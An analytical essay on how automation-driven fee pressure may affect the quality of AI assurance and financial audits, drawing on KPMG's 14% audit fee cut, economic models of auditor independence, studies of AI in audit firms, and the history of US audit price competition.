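# Whether fee pressure from automation will hollow out third-party AI assurance

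## What AI assurance is, who pays for it and how price can affect its quality

AI assurance is the work of measuring how much an AI system, or the company behind it, deserves trust, and reporting the result to others. In third-party assurance, an outside body does this work so that others, such as a hospital choosing diagnostic software, an insurer, a regulator or the public, can rely on it.

Companies that build or sell AI increasingly hire outside bodies to examine it, and they usually choose and pay the examiner themselves. Software can now do part of the examining, which gives these companies a reasonable case for a lower fee. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has already made this argument to the auditor of its own accounts. Whether a cheaper examination is still worth having depends on where the saving comes from.

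### Kinds of assurance and kinds of supplier

Providers told UK regulators that there is no agreed definition of which services count as AI assurance, in interviews for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the regulators' joint body for digital matters. It is still useful to distinguish evaluation, audit and certification, because each produces a different outcome.

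In an evaluation, testers measure what a system can do or how often it fails. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, uses evaluations to study the security risks of advanced AI. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the institute has also worked with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on secure enclaves, which are closed computing environments where outsiders can test a model without exposing the developer's secrets.

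An audit concludes by comparing a system with stated criteria. The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, sells such audits. It assesses a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended, and it measures bias using methods from a published international standard.

A certifier checks whether a company conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and either issues or refuses a certificate. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not the behaviour of any particular model. An accreditation body in turn assesses the certifiers. The UK's accreditation body, UKAS, was still piloting accreditation for this standard in 2025.

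*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from assurance differently. In its definition, an audit looks at a system's outcomes, mostly after release, while assurance also covers the process that produced those outcomes, from the first proposal to monitoring in use. Its assurance method includes interviews with everyone who has a stake in the system, from the company's leaders to its end users. A script can rerun a test on a model's outputs for almost nothing, but it is harder to cut the cost of interviewing a dozen people and noticing that their accounts conflict.

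At least five kinds of supplier provide AI assurance. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which is funded mainly by donations, test the most capable models. Government institutes also test these models, using public money. Specialist AI auditors such as BABL AI examine particular products, such as hiring software. Security certifiers, which have long checked how companies protect data, now also certify against AI standards, and accounting firms sell AI assurance alongside financial audits. The DRCF found that larger providers tend to offer a full technical audit with recommendations tailored to the client, while smaller and less experienced ones often offer a more hands-off governance review.

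The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the first economic analysis of the UK AI assurance market. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) puts the market at 524 firms, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly, firms' sales minus what they buy from other businesses). Only 84 of those firms specialise in AI assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 government study. Another 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance among other things. The rest are AI developers (225) and in-house adopters (33), so nearly half the firms counted make or use AI themselves. The independent part of the market is therefore a good deal smaller than the £1.01 billion total, of which the specialists contribute £0.36 billion. DSIT left out non-profits and academic institutes because they do not sell their services commercially.

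The UK government describes the quality of goods and services in the AI assurance market as "currently unclear". Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but their value is hard to establish, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues one. The technical standards for judging AI systems and their assessors are unfinished. The government also cites the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, which found doubtful metrics in about 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed. That figure includes tools that only mention such a metric, which is less worrying than depending on one. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the technology industry's trade association techUK, says the sector still had no agreed competency framework or professional body in June 2026. Buyers therefore have little except price on which to compare providers.

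### Who pays, and what the payer can see

Under the auditee-pays model, the examined company (the auditee) chooses and pays its examiner. Most company audits and most commercial AI assurance work this way. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, would call such an examiner a second party, because it has a contract with the company it examines. They reserve "third party" for reviewers with no contractual tie, such as a government-appointed auditor, but concede that the distinction is often unclear in practice. The UK government, like most of the assurance industry, calls any outside provider a third party.

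Under auditee-pays, an examiner who displeases a client may lose that client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* cites the warning example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The example shows the danger of depending on a client that pays a great deal, but it offers little evidence about what happens when a client pays too little.

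Dependence matters more because clients and the public mostly cannot tell a careful examination from a careless one. Economists use the term credence good for something the buyer cannot judge even after buying it, and car repair is the usual example. The mechanic decides what the car needs, does the work and reports on it, and a driver whose car then runs well still does not know whether it needed the new part. An auditor likewise decides how much testing the client's risks require, does the testing and reports on it. A seller in that position can do too little work, do too much, or charge too much for what it did.

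The share of audit opinions that prove correct is a weaker guide to audit quality than one might expect. If 95 of 100 companies have sound accounts, an auditor who approves all 100 without opening a file will be right 95 times. This makes the American figures hard to interpret. The chair of the US audit regulator called a 46% rate of deficiencies in inspected audits "unacceptably high". Yet Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, find that audit opinions are very seldom wrong, and they put the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements (corrections of published accounts) at about 0.025% of average annual market value. The two figures do not establish whether inspectors fault lapses that do not matter, most accounts are sound whatever the auditor does, or some errors never come to light.

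Audit fees show signs of the same problem. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting* studied partners in the US operations of the Big Four accounting firms and found that industry specialists charged more even for simple audits, although their clients had fewer restatements only when the audit was difficult. The premium on simple audits was smaller when the gap in knowledge between client and auditor was smaller. Less knowledgeable clients therefore seem to have paid for expertise they did not need, which suggests that some fees could fall without harm.

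AI assurance offers even fewer chances to check the examiner's work. If a hiring tool ranks one group of applicants unfairly, no restatement follows, and rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down.

### Buyers of information and buyers of certificates

How much buyers mind this depends on why they want assurance. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, a March 2026 report from a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, traces demand to regulation, liability and market expectations. Any of these can produce two kinds of buyer. A company that fears a lawsuit over a faulty product wants to know whether the product is faulty, while a company whose customers ask for a certificate on a procurement form wants the certificate and would rather the assessor found no problems.

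Some clients buy assurance to learn how their AI behaves, and others buy it for the sake of appearance. A January 2026 Imperial College London study of the UK defence and security sector found that buyers there want assurance partly because they seek a strategic and operational advantage, which requires AI that works. Elsewhere, the motive is more often appearance. DSIT reports that most users of assurance want to reduce risks to their reputation, and the providers the DRCF interviewed mostly gave the same reason. Assurers told Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, that monitoring after release is the service clients request least. A client that wanted to know how its system behaves would presumably keep monitoring it, though some may do this in-house.

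Partnership on AI expects demand to grow as the quality of assurers rises, which is plausible for buyers of information. A buyer of certificates gains from a more thorough examination only if the people who rely on the certificate can tell the difference, and members of the public in DSIT's focus groups looked for shortcuts such as familiar brands and kitemarks. It is also unclear whether lower fees would bring in many new customers. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), a summary of the Partnership's report by an employee of an AI insurer, lists five causes of weak demand, and high prices are not among them. The five are little awareness of the risks, little awareness of assurance, fragmented regulation, fear of exposing secrets, and the expertise that developers already have in-house.

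Legislation was the most popular remedy at a workshop that Pratt describes, where 46% of 76 respondents picked it as a promising way to raise demand. A law would create buyers, but many of them would want the cheapest report the law accepts, and what that report contains would depend on whether anyone inspects it. The DRCF's interviewees warned that standards without enforceable rules can turn assurance into a checkbox exercise.

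### How price reaches quality

The usual starting point for measuring any of this is a definition from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, which Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count among the two most cited. Audit quality is the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written as a product:

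*audit quality = chance of finding a problem × chance of reporting it once found*

In an invented example, an auditor finds 80% of real problems and reports 90% of those it finds. Quality is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so readers of its reports learn of 72 out of 100 problems. If the client bargains the fee down and the auditor cuts hours to make up the loss, detection might fall to 0.5 and quality to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the auditor instead keeps its hours but reports only 60% of what it finds because it fears losing the client, quality falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

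These two damaged audits look almost identical from outside, but they need different remedies. Better software makes an auditor more likely to find a problem, but not more willing to report it. If the auditor reports only 60% of what it finds, software that catches every problem still yields a quality of 0.6, below the 0.72 the auditor achieved before. An auditor that still reports 90% could use software to raise detection to 95% and reach a quality of about 0.86, perhaps at a lower cost than before. Automation can therefore make an audit both cheaper and better, provided that bargaining over the fee doesn't make the auditor less willing to report what it finds.

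DeAngelo argued that an auditor's independence depends on what it stands to lose. Changing auditors is costly, so an incumbent earns a yearly surplus, or quasi-rent, which the client can threaten to take away. The threat is strongest against an auditor who bid below cost to win the client (low-balling) and needs the later fees to recover the loss. But an auditor caught hiding a problem may lose its other clients too, and DeAngelo concluded that large firms should be more independent because they have more to lose. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had shown that the learning curve on which her account depends exists, and that she left the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a breach very vague.

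Some evidence suggests that auditors are not more lenient with large, valuable clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, in a sample of potentially distressed companies, the larger ones were more likely to receive a going-concern report, a public warning that the company may not survive. It attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations, but a new AI auditor may have little reputation to protect.

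### Hollowing out, and three quantities that look alike

Hollowing out means that assurance reports keep appearing with less and less work behind them. It can happen inside a firm through thin work, when staff run fewer tests, interview fewer people and reuse last year's text. The extreme case is the audit mill, a firm that signs many cheap, near-identical reports with little testing. Hollowing out can also happen across a market through supplier exit, when fees no longer cover careful work and the firms able to do it leave or never enter. Exit is hard to spot because the number of suppliers may rise even as the capable ones leave. UK assurance firms, especially smaller ones, already tell the UK government that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills, and a firm earning lower fees has less to offer them.

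A lower fee does not by itself imply either form. The fee is what the client pays, the cost is what the auditor spends on wages, software and other inputs, and effort is the testing and judgement that go into the work. Arguments about cheaper audits often confuse the three, partly because, as Simunic and Stein noted, outsiders can observe only the fee, which is a unit price multiplied by the quantity of auditing. Another invented example shows what outsiders can miss when they see only the fee. Staff time costs the auditor £100 an hour, and a test takes two hours by hand.

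| | Fee | Staff hours | Cost to the auditor | Tests done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit | £120,000 | 1,000 | £100,000 | 500 |
| Audit with new software (£5,000) | £90,000 | 700 | £75,000 | 500 |
| Audit with no software and a lower fee | £90,000 | 750 | £75,000 | 375 |

If the fee had stayed at £120,000 after the software arrived, the auditor would have kept an extra £25,000, as clients who ask for a discount suspect. With the discount, the automated audit and the squeezed one have the same fee, cost and £15,000 profit, but the squeezed audit has lost a quarter of its tests. Timesheets would be misleading, because the squeezed audit took more hours despite including fewer tests.

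## KPMG's demand for a cheaper audit because of AI

Grant Thornton UK, a mid-sized accounting firm, audits KPMG International, the UK-based organisation that coordinates KPMG's member firms. In talks in 2025, KPMG told Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor unless the fee fell significantly, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to the Financial Times. The Irish Times also ran the report, as *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*. KPMG International's audit fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025. Grant Thornton would have been paid in pounds, so the cut in that currency may be slightly different.

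KPMG also argued that its books were not especially complicated, and that Grant Thornton had been its auditor long enough to do the work faster. In DeAngelo's terms, KPMG was asking for part of the surplus that an incumbent auditor earns from knowing its client. Losing that surplus need not make an auditor less independent, since the auditor loses less if a less profitable client leaves. But familiarity with a client can also weaken an audit. The *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists overreliance on the previous year's work among the common causes of weak audits.

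Grant Thornton declined to discuss the negotiation, but told the Financial Times that good audits "rely heavily on expert human judgment", that its fees cover both its people and the technology they use, and that pricing may change as those two do. Its head of digital audit had written in December that audit work was becoming "faster" and "smarter", a claim a client could use to argue for a discount. KPMG would not discuss the fee either, but said that AI costs money to develop and run even where it creates efficiencies, and that its main effect on audit will probably be better quality. KPMG also sells audits, and its own clients can expect the same answer if they ask for a 14% cut.

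The fee is well documented in accounts that KPMG International filed at Companies House, the UK's public register, but the evidence for the demand, the threat and the argument about AI comes from unnamed people. Neither firm has published the hours worked or the tests done, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 14% fee cut came from AI, how much from familiarity with the client and how much from bargaining, or whether the 2025 audit was less thorough than the previous one.

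KPMG is also an unusual buyer because its negotiator, Michaela Peisger, had spent years as an audit partner at its German firm. She was probably better placed than almost any other finance chief to know how much Grant Thornton could save. Companies that cite her discount as a precedent will mostly be guessing how much their own auditors can save. By the end of August 2026, clients were pressing the Big Four and the consultancy Accenture for savings, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026).

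### When a discount exceeds the saving

Suppose an audit costs 100 to carry out and sells for 110, earning the auditor 10. A 14% cut lowers the fee to 94.6. The auditor's profit then depends on how much automation has actually reduced the cost.

| Cost after automation | Fee after the cut | Auditor's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 94.6 | 14.6 |
| 84.6 | 94.6 | 10 |
| 90 | 94.6 | 4.6 |
| 95 | 94.6 | −0.4 |

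If the audit costs 80, the client pays less and the auditor still earns more than before, so the fee gives the auditor no reason to skimp. If it costs 95, the auditor loses money. It can subsidise the audit from other work for a while, resign, or cut effort. To restore a margin of 10 by cutting effort alone, it would have to remove 10.4 of the remaining 95, or about a ninth of the audit.

The auditor keeps its margin only if it saves at least as much money as it gives up in the discount. With a fee of 110 and costs of 100, a 14% discount is 15.4, so costs must fall by 15.4%. A smaller saving reduces the margin first and the audit work later. A client who asks for 14% off because AI has made auditing 14% cheaper is therefore asking for slightly too much, though an auditor with a large margin could afford it. Even a sufficient saving doesn't guarantee a good audit, because an auditor whose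 work nobody checks can cut effort at any fee.

Automation can greatly reduce the time a single audit procedure takes. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) cites research in which drones and counting software cut the time needed for inventory counts by 97%, from 681 hours to 19. But if counting inventory made up 5% of an audit's hours, this would shorten the whole audit by less than 5%.

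Checking the software's work takes time too. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents on audit tasks for invented companies whose records resemble real audit files. It found that agents finish the tasks considerably faster than auditors but make errors that could have serious consequences if no one catches them. The agents also wrote their working papers in ways that made it harder to follow what they had done and why. The paper recommends using agents as assistants under professional supervision, which must also be paid for. The benchmark leaves out the weeks that auditors spend asking people at the client for documents and explanations, and that part of the audit may be slow to shrink.

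In a hypothetical audit, software takes over 30% of the work, and running and checking it costs a third of what that work used to cost. The auditor saves 20%, as in the table's first row. If running and checking the software costs two-thirds of the old amount instead, the saving falls to 10%. If software can also take over only 15% of the audit, the saving falls to 5%, as in the last row, where the discount forces a loss. The same calculation applies to automated tests of AI models, since somebody has to interpret the results.

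Fee pressure is also risky because auditors pay most of the cost of software before the first audit and have to spread it over all their clients. Suppose a firm spends 1,000 a year on a system that lowers the direct cost of each of its 100 audits from 100 to 80. With its share of the system included, each audit costs 90. The firm will probably still accept a client's offer of 85, because losing the client would save it only 80. But if all 100 clients offer 85, the firm loses 500 a year, even though each discount looked reasonable when the firm agreed to it. One cheap audit at KPMG International is therefore less of a worry than a general expectation that AI should make audits cheaper.

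### Why fees rose anyway

So far that expectation has had no visible effect on the overall market. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) paid a record $18.7 billion in audit fees for fiscal 2025, according to *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), a twenty-year review by Ideagen, which tracks such disclosures. Average total fees per company rose from $3.14 million to $3.36 million, the fourth consecutive annual increase. An earlier Ideagen survey of Europe found that average audit fees had risen in every country but one.

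These averages are easy to misread. Only 6,674 companies reported fees for 2025, the fewest in the series. Dividing $18.7 billion among them gives about $2.8 million each, so the $3.36 million figure evidently includes other fees that companies paid to their auditors. The average can also rise when small companies drop out. For example, five small companies that pay $0.5 million each and five large ones that pay $5 million each average $2.75 million. If three of the small ones leave the stock market and the large ones all negotiate 5% off, the average rises to about $3.5 million, although no company is paying more.

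Departures cannot be the whole explanation in the US, because they would have lowered the total, which also rose. Some of the increase presumably comes from inflation, and some from companies that grew and needed a larger audit. Auditors may also have done more tests at a lower price per test.

Averages also hide small audits almost completely. The Big Four collect 69% of these fees, mostly from companies far larger than KPMG International, which paid less than a twentieth of the median S&P 500 audit fee. Three hundred discounts the size of KPMG's would come to less than 0.1% of the American total. Fee pressure could still be thinning out the audits of small companies despite the record total. The SEC figures also exclude private companies.

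Partners whom Law and Shen interviewed gave three reasons why auditors have not had to pass their savings on to clients: the high initial cost of AI, the continuing need to comply with auditing standards, and higher pay. A standard that requires a procedure still applies after software has made the procedure look redundant, so automation may add work before it removes any. Partners have an interest in explaining why their fees should not fall, but Law and Shen also found no sign in their own data that AI had lowered the total cost of an audit.

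Competition probably also matters. A multinational bank that threatens to leave its auditor has very few other firms to choose from. KPMG International, with simple books and a fee of a few hundred thousand dollars, had many more, so its threat was more credible. If competition does matter, AI-related fee discounts should appear first among small and mid-sized clients.

Clients' own use of AI pushes audit fees in both directions. A study of US public companies from 2010 to 2022, posted by the University of British Columbia, found no systematic change in fees when clients adopted AI. Fees fell when clients used AI in their internal processes, but when they built it into their products, their reporting became more complex and riskier, and auditors increased their scrutiny.

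Many finance departments have yet to notice much difference from AI. The median S&P 500 company paid $7.96 million for its 2024 audit, according to *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, an annual survey by FERF, the research foundation of an association of finance executives. FERF describes fees as relatively steady and says AI is advancing faster in auditors' work than clients are noticing. The 95 respondents in FERF's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value* (2026) were evenly split on whether AI improves audits. Clients who doubt the value of an audit and hear that it has become cheaper to produce are likely to ask for discounts. The FRC expects pressure on traditional fee structures for much the same reason, as firms weigh their efficiency gains against the cost of the technology.

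### What studies of AI in audit firms found

There is some evidence that cheaper audits are simply better made. The best-known is a 2022 study of the 36 largest US accounting firms by Fedyk and colleagues, which Law and Shen later re-examined. Fedyk and colleagues used employees' online CVs to count how many people at each firm worked on AI between 2010 and 2019, and compared firms that hired many of them with firms that hired few.

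Their results suggest that firms that invested in AI did better work with fewer people and charged slightly less for it. For a typical increase in a firm's share of AI workers over three years (one standard deviation), the likelihood that a client would later have to restate its accounts fell by 5%. Fees were 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three. The number of accounting employees was 3.6% lower after three years and 7.1% lower after four, with the losses falling on junior employees.

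Clients of audit firms that invested in AI got about 2% off their fees over three years, much less than the 14% KPMG got in one. The comparison is rough, because the 2% corresponds to a given increase in AI hiring rather than to everything automation could save, and the tools have improved greatly since 2019. Still, it gives some idea of the savings auditors passed on before clients began threatening to leave over AI.

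Law and Shen compared 648 individual offices of 163 firms over almost the same years, before and after each office hired its first AI employee, with offices that had not hired one. They also found better audits. Offices with AI staff warned more accurately about companies in danger of failing and gave more accurate opinions on clients' internal controls, and their clients had fewer of the most serious restatements. But auditor jobs at these offices rose by 4.3% relative to the others, and Law and Shen found no evidence of lower fees. When they repeated the earlier study's staffing analysis, its result depended on controlling for both firm size and Big Four membership, which are closely correlated. Including both can make an effect look stronger than it is.

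The two studies agree on quality but disagree about jobs and fees. Their agreement is encouraging, but it offers limited support for a cheap automated audit. If Law and Shen are right, quality rose at offices that were using the software while adding auditors and not cutting fees, so their study did not observe what happens when software replaces auditors.

It is also hard to be sure that AI caused the improvement. A firm that can afford AI specialists may also be improving its training and dropping its riskiest clients. Law and Shen tried to address this by using the local supply of AI talent, which makes hiring easier but has little to do with how well an office is run. That helps, though cities with many AI specialists may also have companies with better records.

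Restatements are an imperfect measure because someone has to discover an error before a company can correct it, so fewer restatements can mean better accounts or less thorough auditing. In the study that UBC posted, companies that put AI in their products had more restatements but no more material misstatements. The study suggests that closer monitoring was catching more errors.

Both studies of audit firms stop in 2019, before generative AI. The software they cover mostly looked for unusual transactions in large sets of records, whereas some firms now use AI to carry out audit procedures and write the documentation. Software that finds more anomalies gives auditors more to investigate, but AI that writes the working papers can replace the hours in which a junior auditor would have noticed a problem.

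### What firms measure and what inspectors find

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covered the six largest UK audit firms, including KPMG, and found that none formally measured how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Mostly they tracked how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. They also tested whether each tool worked as intended before releasing it, but a tool can pass that test and still lead auditors to stop asking questions. The firms supplied their answers in 2024 and planned to improve, so the finding may be out of date. Still, when KPMG argued to Grant Thornton in 2025 that AI should make its audit cheaper, the largest firms had recently been unable to quantify how such tools affected the quality of their own audits.

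In the 2025/26 cycle, the FRC inspected 116 audits of listed companies, banks, insurers and similar bodies, and judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. The number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three. These results show no sign of a collapse in audit quality as automation spread.

The inspections are a weak test of AI, though. Inspectors saw machine scoring of transactions and automated matching of evidence fairly often, but little generative AI, and the FRC is only now planning a review of how the largest firms control it. The FRC also added some lower-risk audits to its sample for the six largest firms this year, although it found no significant difference in quality between those and the riskier ones.

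The overall result was steady, but results varied widely between firms. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each had good results on at least 89% of their inspected audits, against 50% at BDO. Among the firms outside the largest six, a group that includes Grant Thornton UK, the figure was 46%, up from 38%. That group had only 13 inspections in all and its members varied a great deal, so the figure can't be used to judge Grant Thornton. Still, smaller firms have less money for software and need to improve more, so a deep discount would hurt them more.

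Internationally, by contrast, regulators in 52 jurisdictions found at least one deficiency in 292 of the 836 listed-company audits they inspected for the 2025 survey, or 35%, up from 34% a year earlier (Ho, 2026, *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*). The share fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 and has risen every year since.

Neither the rise in deficiencies since 2022 nor the long fall before it, when firms were also investing in automation, is strong evidence of how AI affects audit quality. Regulators choose the audits they consider risky, so the sample is not representative and its make-up can change. A deficiency means that the auditor gathered too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. About 91% of the inspections concerned financial years that ended in 2023 or 2024, before KPMG's negotiation and before most of the current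 tools.

EY's improved US inspection results show how hard it is to separate the effect of AI from other changes. The firm credits the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But it had also dropped some audit clients, given difficult accounting questions to central teams, and moved more than two-thirds of its work to before the client's year-end, according to Bloomberg Government's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains*. Any of these changes could improve an audit without AI. EY expects the benefits of its newest AI tools to appear only in later inspections.

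To separate the effect of automation from the effect of a lower fee, a researcher would need to compare similar audits at the same firm with and without the new tools, and at both the old fee and a discount in each case. They would also need the hours worked, the tests done and an independent check of what the auditors missed. Audit firms hold most of these records but do not publish them, and inspectors do not break down their published totals by fee or software. Research on earlier fee cuts can at least show what auditors did when fees fell and no new technology offset the lower fee.

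## Price competition among American auditors from the 1970s to the 2008 recession

Until 1972, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, forbade its members to make competitive bids, which its ethics code described as unprofessional and against the public interest. Defenders of the ban thought that accountants who competed on price would lower their standards. There are now about fifty years of evidence on whether they were right.

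### How the bans fell

On 1 June 1972 the Department of Justice (1972) sued the AICPA, accusing it of eliminating price competition among its roughly 74,000 members. Five weeks later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1972) declared the AICPA rule at issue void and ordered the AICPA to send a copy of the judgment to every new member for the next five years. The AICPA had agreed to settle before the suit was filed, so there was no trial and no court examined whether price competition harmed audits.

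The judgment did not bind the state boards that license accountants. Texas kept its ban on competitive bidding until the federal courts found that it, too, broke antitrust law (*United States v. Texas State Board of Public Accountancy*, 5th Cir. 1979).

Accountants cannot compete much on price if they may not approach other firms' clients. Millspaugh (1995), in *The Supreme Court and State Restraints on CPA Business Solicitation*, traces how this restriction was loosened. The AICPA's code had banned soliciting other members' clients since 1917. Under pressure from the Justice Department and two Supreme Court rulings, the AICPA allowed truthful advertising in 1978 and direct, uninvited solicitation in 1979. A special committee later considered restoring the ban but advised against it, partly because a legal fight would probably cost over $1 million and end in defeat. Sixteen state boards still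 banned in-person solicitation in 1991, two years before the Supreme Court ruled against Florida's ban.

Price competition therefore arrived over two decades, at different times in different states, which makes it hard to compare audits before and after. Doron's *Revisiting the Antitrust Investigations into the U.S. Accounting Profession 1966-1990* notes that people often blame the investigations for making accounting more competitive. But nobody had measured audit quality before 1972 in a way that later researchers could repeat.

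### Time pressure and false signatures

The first serious study of the consequences came from the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, which the AICPA appointed in 1974. It is usually called the Cohen Commission, after its chairman, Manuel Cohen. Its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) describes intense price competition. Companies that had recently changed auditors reported that audit firms were willing to guarantee a fee for several years, reopen a price after a rival's offer, or charge as little as half their normal rates.

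The commission gave a plausible explanation for the price competition. The finance officers who usually negotiated audit fees got about the same value from a clean opinion whichever reputable firm signed it, so they shopped on price. Investors relied on the opinion but could not see what the client had given up for a lower fee. The firms had also hired specialists and opened new offices, and these fixed costs made them more willing to accept low fees. The cost of software can have the same effect today.

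The commission suspected that low fees were forcing auditors to rush, but could not document it. It tried twice to study how firms set fees and could not get the information. It had more evidence of the rushing. Its staff spent over 1,000 hours on cases of alleged audit failure, and often found that a partner was supervising fifteen or twenty audits, many with the same year-end, and had too little time to review the work. Deadlines caused much of the time pressure, especially when a company was about to sell shares. The commission's staff traced no failure to a tight budget of hours, though the commission thought that only interviews with the staff on those audits would have revealed one.

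The commission also surveyed auditors in 1976. It received 1,526 completed questionnaires, 1,126 from accountants still in public practice and 400 from people who had left. The most disturbing answers concerned premature sign-off, in which an auditor signs for a required step without doing it.

| | Still in practice | Had left |
|---|---|---|
| Had signed for a required step without doing it or noting the omission | 58% | 60% |
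| Had done so because of the time budget | 22% | 30% |
| Had done so because of a client's deadline | 12% | 14% |
| Had finished work in their own time without reporting the hours | 52% | 65% |
| Thought that negotiated fees unduly influenced audit programmes and time budgets | 56% | 65% |

The 58% figure is alarming but easy to exaggerate, because it counts anyone who had ever signed for a step they had not done. About 80% of them said they had done so fewer than ten times and were satisfied with the examination as a whole. Fewer than half blamed the time budget for their own false signatures. When the commission asked for the main reason auditors in general did it, 633 respondents cited time budgets, but 364 said that the auditor considered the step immaterial or unnecessary. Signing for a skipped step is harmful even if the step was pointless, because the partner relies on those signatures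 when deciding whether to approve the accounts.

Unreported hours also make later audit budgets too small. Suppose an audit takes 1,000 hours but the fee covers 900, and the staff do the other 100 at home without recording them. The partner sees an audit that met its budget and plans the next one for 900 hours, or perhaps 850 if the client asks for another discount. Eventually the staff have no free time left to make up the difference. One respondent, describing the pressure to finish in much less time than the year before, said, "Nobody ever asks how you succeeded in such situations."

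The survey suggests that tight budgets did more to stop auditors finding problems than to stop them reporting what they found. Only 4% of respondents said they had ever failed to adjust a client's accounts because the adjustment would have hurt the client financially. This answer is somewhat more credible because the auditors admitted to other misconduct. Still, 23% of those in practice believed that a relationship with a client had compromised their firm's independence, most often because the fee was important or the firm feared losing a large client. Junior staff may not have been present when partners gave in to clients.

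The survey can't show that price competition made matters worse, because the respondents had volunteered and nobody had asked the same questions before the bidding ban ended. But about half of those still in practice thought that pressure to reduce hours had grown over the previous three years. Automated testing would make it harder to sign falsely for some work, because software can record whether a test ran. It would be less help in showing whether the person who signed for reviewing the results had read them.

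### Why an auditor would bid below cost

The commission thought accounting firms should generally be free to set their own prices, but it made an exception for low first-year fees that an auditor expected to recover later. The AICPA already held that an auditor lost its independence if a client owed it more than a year's fees, because the auditor then had a financial interest in the client's success. The commission argued that an auditor waiting to recover an early loss was in the same position.

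DeAngelo disagreed in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981), a companion to the paper that supplied the definition of audit quality. Chu, Simunic and colleagues restate her model in *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets* (2014). In the model, all auditors are equally good, and each can audit a given client for a yearly cost *A*. A new auditor also pays a start-up cost *K* in the first year to learn how the client's business and records work. A client that changes auditors pays a switching cost *S*, which includes, for example, staff time spent choosing and briefing the new auditor. The interest rate is *r*.

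Let *F₁* be the auditor's fee in the first year and *F* its fee in every later year. The engagement is then worth this much to the auditor when it bids:

*(F₁ − A − K) + (F − A)/r*

The first term is the profit or loss in the first year. The second is the value of all the later surpluses, since a surplus received every year forever is worth the yearly amount divided by the interest rate. Rival auditors keep lowering their bids until the whole engagement is worth nothing more than a normal return, which gives:

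*F₁ = A + K − (F − A)/r*

After the first year, the incumbent can charge more than a newcomer would, but only up to the point where the client would gain by leaving. A client that leaves pays the newcomer's first-year fee plus its own switching cost. The highest fee that keeps the client is therefore:

*F = F₁ + S*

Putting the two equations together gives the yearly surplus, or quasi-rent, and the first bid:

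*F − A = r(K + S)/(1 + r)*

*F₁ = A + K − (K + S)/(1 + r)*

Suppose that a yearly audit costs the auditor 100, the start-up cost is 30, the switching cost is 20 and the interest rate is 10%. The winning first bid is 84.5, but the first audit costs 130, so the auditor loses 45.5. Later fees are 104.5, which leaves a surplus of about 4.5 a year. At the end of the first year, those future surpluses are worth 45.5, which equals the initial loss and is the amount the auditor would forfeit by losing the client.

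DeAngelo argued that the surplus an auditor expects to earn from a client in later years threatens its independence, and that the first-year loss does not, because it is already sunk. If someone refunded the auditor's 45.5 loss after the first year, losing the client would still cost it 45.5 in future surplus. Auditors bid low because they are competing for that surplus, and banning low bids would not remove it.

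Under these equations, a ban on low bids could even make auditors less independent. If no auditor may bid below its first-year cost, a client that leaves has to pay the new auditor 130 and another 20 in switching costs. The incumbent can then charge up to 150 a year for an audit that costs it 100, which raises its stake from 45.5 to 500. A real client would probably bargain the price down, but a minimum price for new auditors would still make it easier for the incumbent to charge more.

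Later theorists questioned how much the stake matters. Magee and Tseng, in *Audit Pricing and Independence* (1990), pointed out that a client gains nothing by dismissing its auditor if every other auditor would object to the same accounts. The threat to leave is therefore strongest where auditors can reasonably disagree about what the rules require. Many accounting disputes come down to judgement despite detailed rules. Standards for AI assurance are still unfinished, so a client that dislikes one assessor's view has a better chance than an audit client of finding another who sincerely disagrees.

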